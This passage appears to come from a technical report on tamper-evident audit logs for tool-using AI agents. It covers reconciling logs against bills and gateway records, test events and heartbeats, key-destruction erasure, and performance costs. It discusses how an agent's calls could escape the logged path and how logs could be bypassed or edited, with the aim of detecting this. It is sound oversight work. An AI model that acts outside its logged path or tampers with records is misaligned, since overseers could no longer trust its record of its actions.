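For most agents, the practical test of completeness is reconciliation. An auditor compares the log with a record that someone else keeps, such as a tool owner's log, a bill or a network log.

Suppose a tool supplier bills the shop for 10,000 calls in November, but the agent's log contains only 9,940. If the bill is correct and covers the same agent and period, at least 60 calls, or 0.6%, are missing from the log. The shop can't use that log to show that the agent made no other calls.

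The totals don't show the cause of the gap or its full size. Matching individual calls, the shop might find 80 on the bill with no log entry and 20 in the log that aren't on the bill. The two records would share 9,920 calls, yet their totals would differ by only 60. The shop should therefore check each billed call against the log, to find calls the log lacks, and each log entry against the bill, to find calls that may never have reached the tool. Neither check finds a call that is missing from both records, such as a free call that the log dropped.

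If the shop can identify the 60 calls, their pattern may point to an explanation.

| Pattern in the missing calls | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| All within the same two minutes | Overflow or a restart | Drop counts and restart times |
| All in the last hour of the month | The two companies use different time zones | The log for the following month |
| Each one follows an identical logged call within seconds | The supplier billed automatic retries that the log counts once | The retry settings |
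| All from an unfamiliar network address | Another program or person used the shop's key | The key's access records |
| All to one function of the tool | The software never logs that function | A test call to it |
| Mostly calls that broke the shop's rules | Someone may have bypassed or edited the log | The hash chain and its outside anchor |

Sequence numbers narrow the possibilities further. If the agent's software numbers its calls and 60 numbers are missing from the log, the software made those calls and the records disappeared afterwards. If the log runs from 1 to 9,940 without a gap, the software may never have recorded the missing calls, someone else may have made them, or someone may have renumbered the log.

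In a smaller example from Zhao, a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, while the agent's signed and chained log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao leaves the question undecided until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows who sent the email.

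The second record is often much less detailed than the first. A bill may show when a call took place and what it cost, but not what the agent asked for. If one of the 60 calls was the query before the $480 refund, the shop would know that the query happened but not what price it returned. The second record also has to be independent of the first, because if the supplier calculated its bill from the agent's log, the bill would have the same omissions.

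Zhao recommends naming a second writer for each kind of consequential action and routinely comparing the two records. To limit the harm to privacy, the second record should hold only the details needed for the comparison. Matching records across several organisations is harder, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists it as an unsolved problem.

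An agent's output can sometimes replace a small part of a missing log. *Auditable Agents* describes a method that uses signals in the text to work out which of four to six cooperating agents wrote each passage. The passages it identified overlapped with the true ones by 81% to 84%. The method does not show which agent passed work to which, or recover a tool call that left no trace in the text.

### Test events and heartbeats

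When an event has no second record to check the log against, an operator can use known test events, like those that could have exposed the gap in Anthropic's safeguards. The shop could ask the agent to refund one cent to a test account every hour, then look for the tool call, the approval and the monitor's decision. A missing record would show which part of the path had failed.

Successful tests are weaker evidence, because a log that loses a random 0.6% of events still has a 55% chance of keeping all 100 test events (0.994¹⁰⁰). The shop would need about 500 test events for a 95% chance of losing at least one. Real losses are often not random, so the tests should also cover the conditions that cause them, such as busy periods, very long tool results and tasks that start subagents. The shop should keep the list of tests outside the log, because otherwise one failure could remove both a test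 event and the evidence that someone sent it.

A heartbeat is a test record that the system writes at regular intervals, like the one that could have revealed Microsoft's stuck uploads. It can also include numbers, for example that the system has written 412 events since the last heartbeat, dropped none and reached record 88,412. If an auditor later finds only 409 events for that interval, three have disappeared since the heartbeat was written.

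Sending each heartbeat and the latest hash to an outside party both anchors the chain and publishes the drop count. But the logging software can count only the events that reach it, so heartbeats don't reveal capture gaps, which reconciliation and test events can find.

### Erasing content without breaking the chain

A customer may have a right to have their data erased, but deleting a record breaks a hash chain. An operator can instead encrypt each record's content with a separate key and build the chain from hashes of the encrypted content. To erase a record's content, the operator destroys every copy of its key. Nobody can then read the content, but the chain still passes its checks.

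When content passes its retention period, the system in *aiAuthZ* also clears the encrypted text, marks the row as redacted and adds the redaction to the chain. An auditor can still confirm that the agent requested an action and whether the system allowed it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues hash the readable content instead of the encrypted version. If that content is short or predictable, someone could still recover it after the key was destroyed by hashing guesses until one matched. Mixing a secret random value into the content before hashing it, and destroying that value with the key, would prevent this. Their system also derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so destroying one event's key is not enough if someone still has the batch key and can derive it again.

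Whether any of this satisfies the GDPR is uncertain. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that it does, and say the answer depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether someone could link the remaining details to a person. If the kettle customer's email is unreadable but the record still shows an order number, a time and a refund of $480, the shop can easily work out who the customer is, so it would probably have to remove or replace the order number as well.

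For an investigator, destroying the key has the same effect as deleting the text. An operator could destroy a key to get rid of an incriminating prompt and still present an intact chain. A legal hold should therefore cover keys as well as records, and the log should show who requested each erasure and who approved it.

Crosby and Wallach's tree also lets an operator label the events it must keep, later delete others under an agreed rule, and prove that it removed no labelled event.

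### What the protection costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured their full system at a median of 47.6 microseconds (millionths of a second) and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. For 10,000 tasks a day with 64 events each, the full system would add about 1.7 milliseconds to each task and 154 MB of storage a day compared with the plain log. Most of their tests used simulated events on one computer. On 38 events from real coding agents, the added time was about 14 microseconds per event.

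They anchored the log on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. They estimate that anchoring once per 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Anchoring the shop's 640,000 daily events would cost about $15 a day on the cheaper network. The shop may not need a blockchain, though. The researchers consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if both sides already trust it. A blockchain is most useful when organisations in a dispute have not agreed on a neutral party.

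The median also doesn't reflect the roughly one event in 100 that took some 30 milliseconds because the software was closing a batch and signing its anchor. If the log has to wait for this step, the average rises to roughly 0.35 milliseconds per event, which limits the system to under 3,000 events per second. The shop's 25 stuck sessions produced 5,000 per second, so protection against tampering could itself make the buffer overflow. Moving the signing to a separate process avoids most of the delay. When Crosby and Wallach did this, their log went from handling 1,750 events per second to 10,500.
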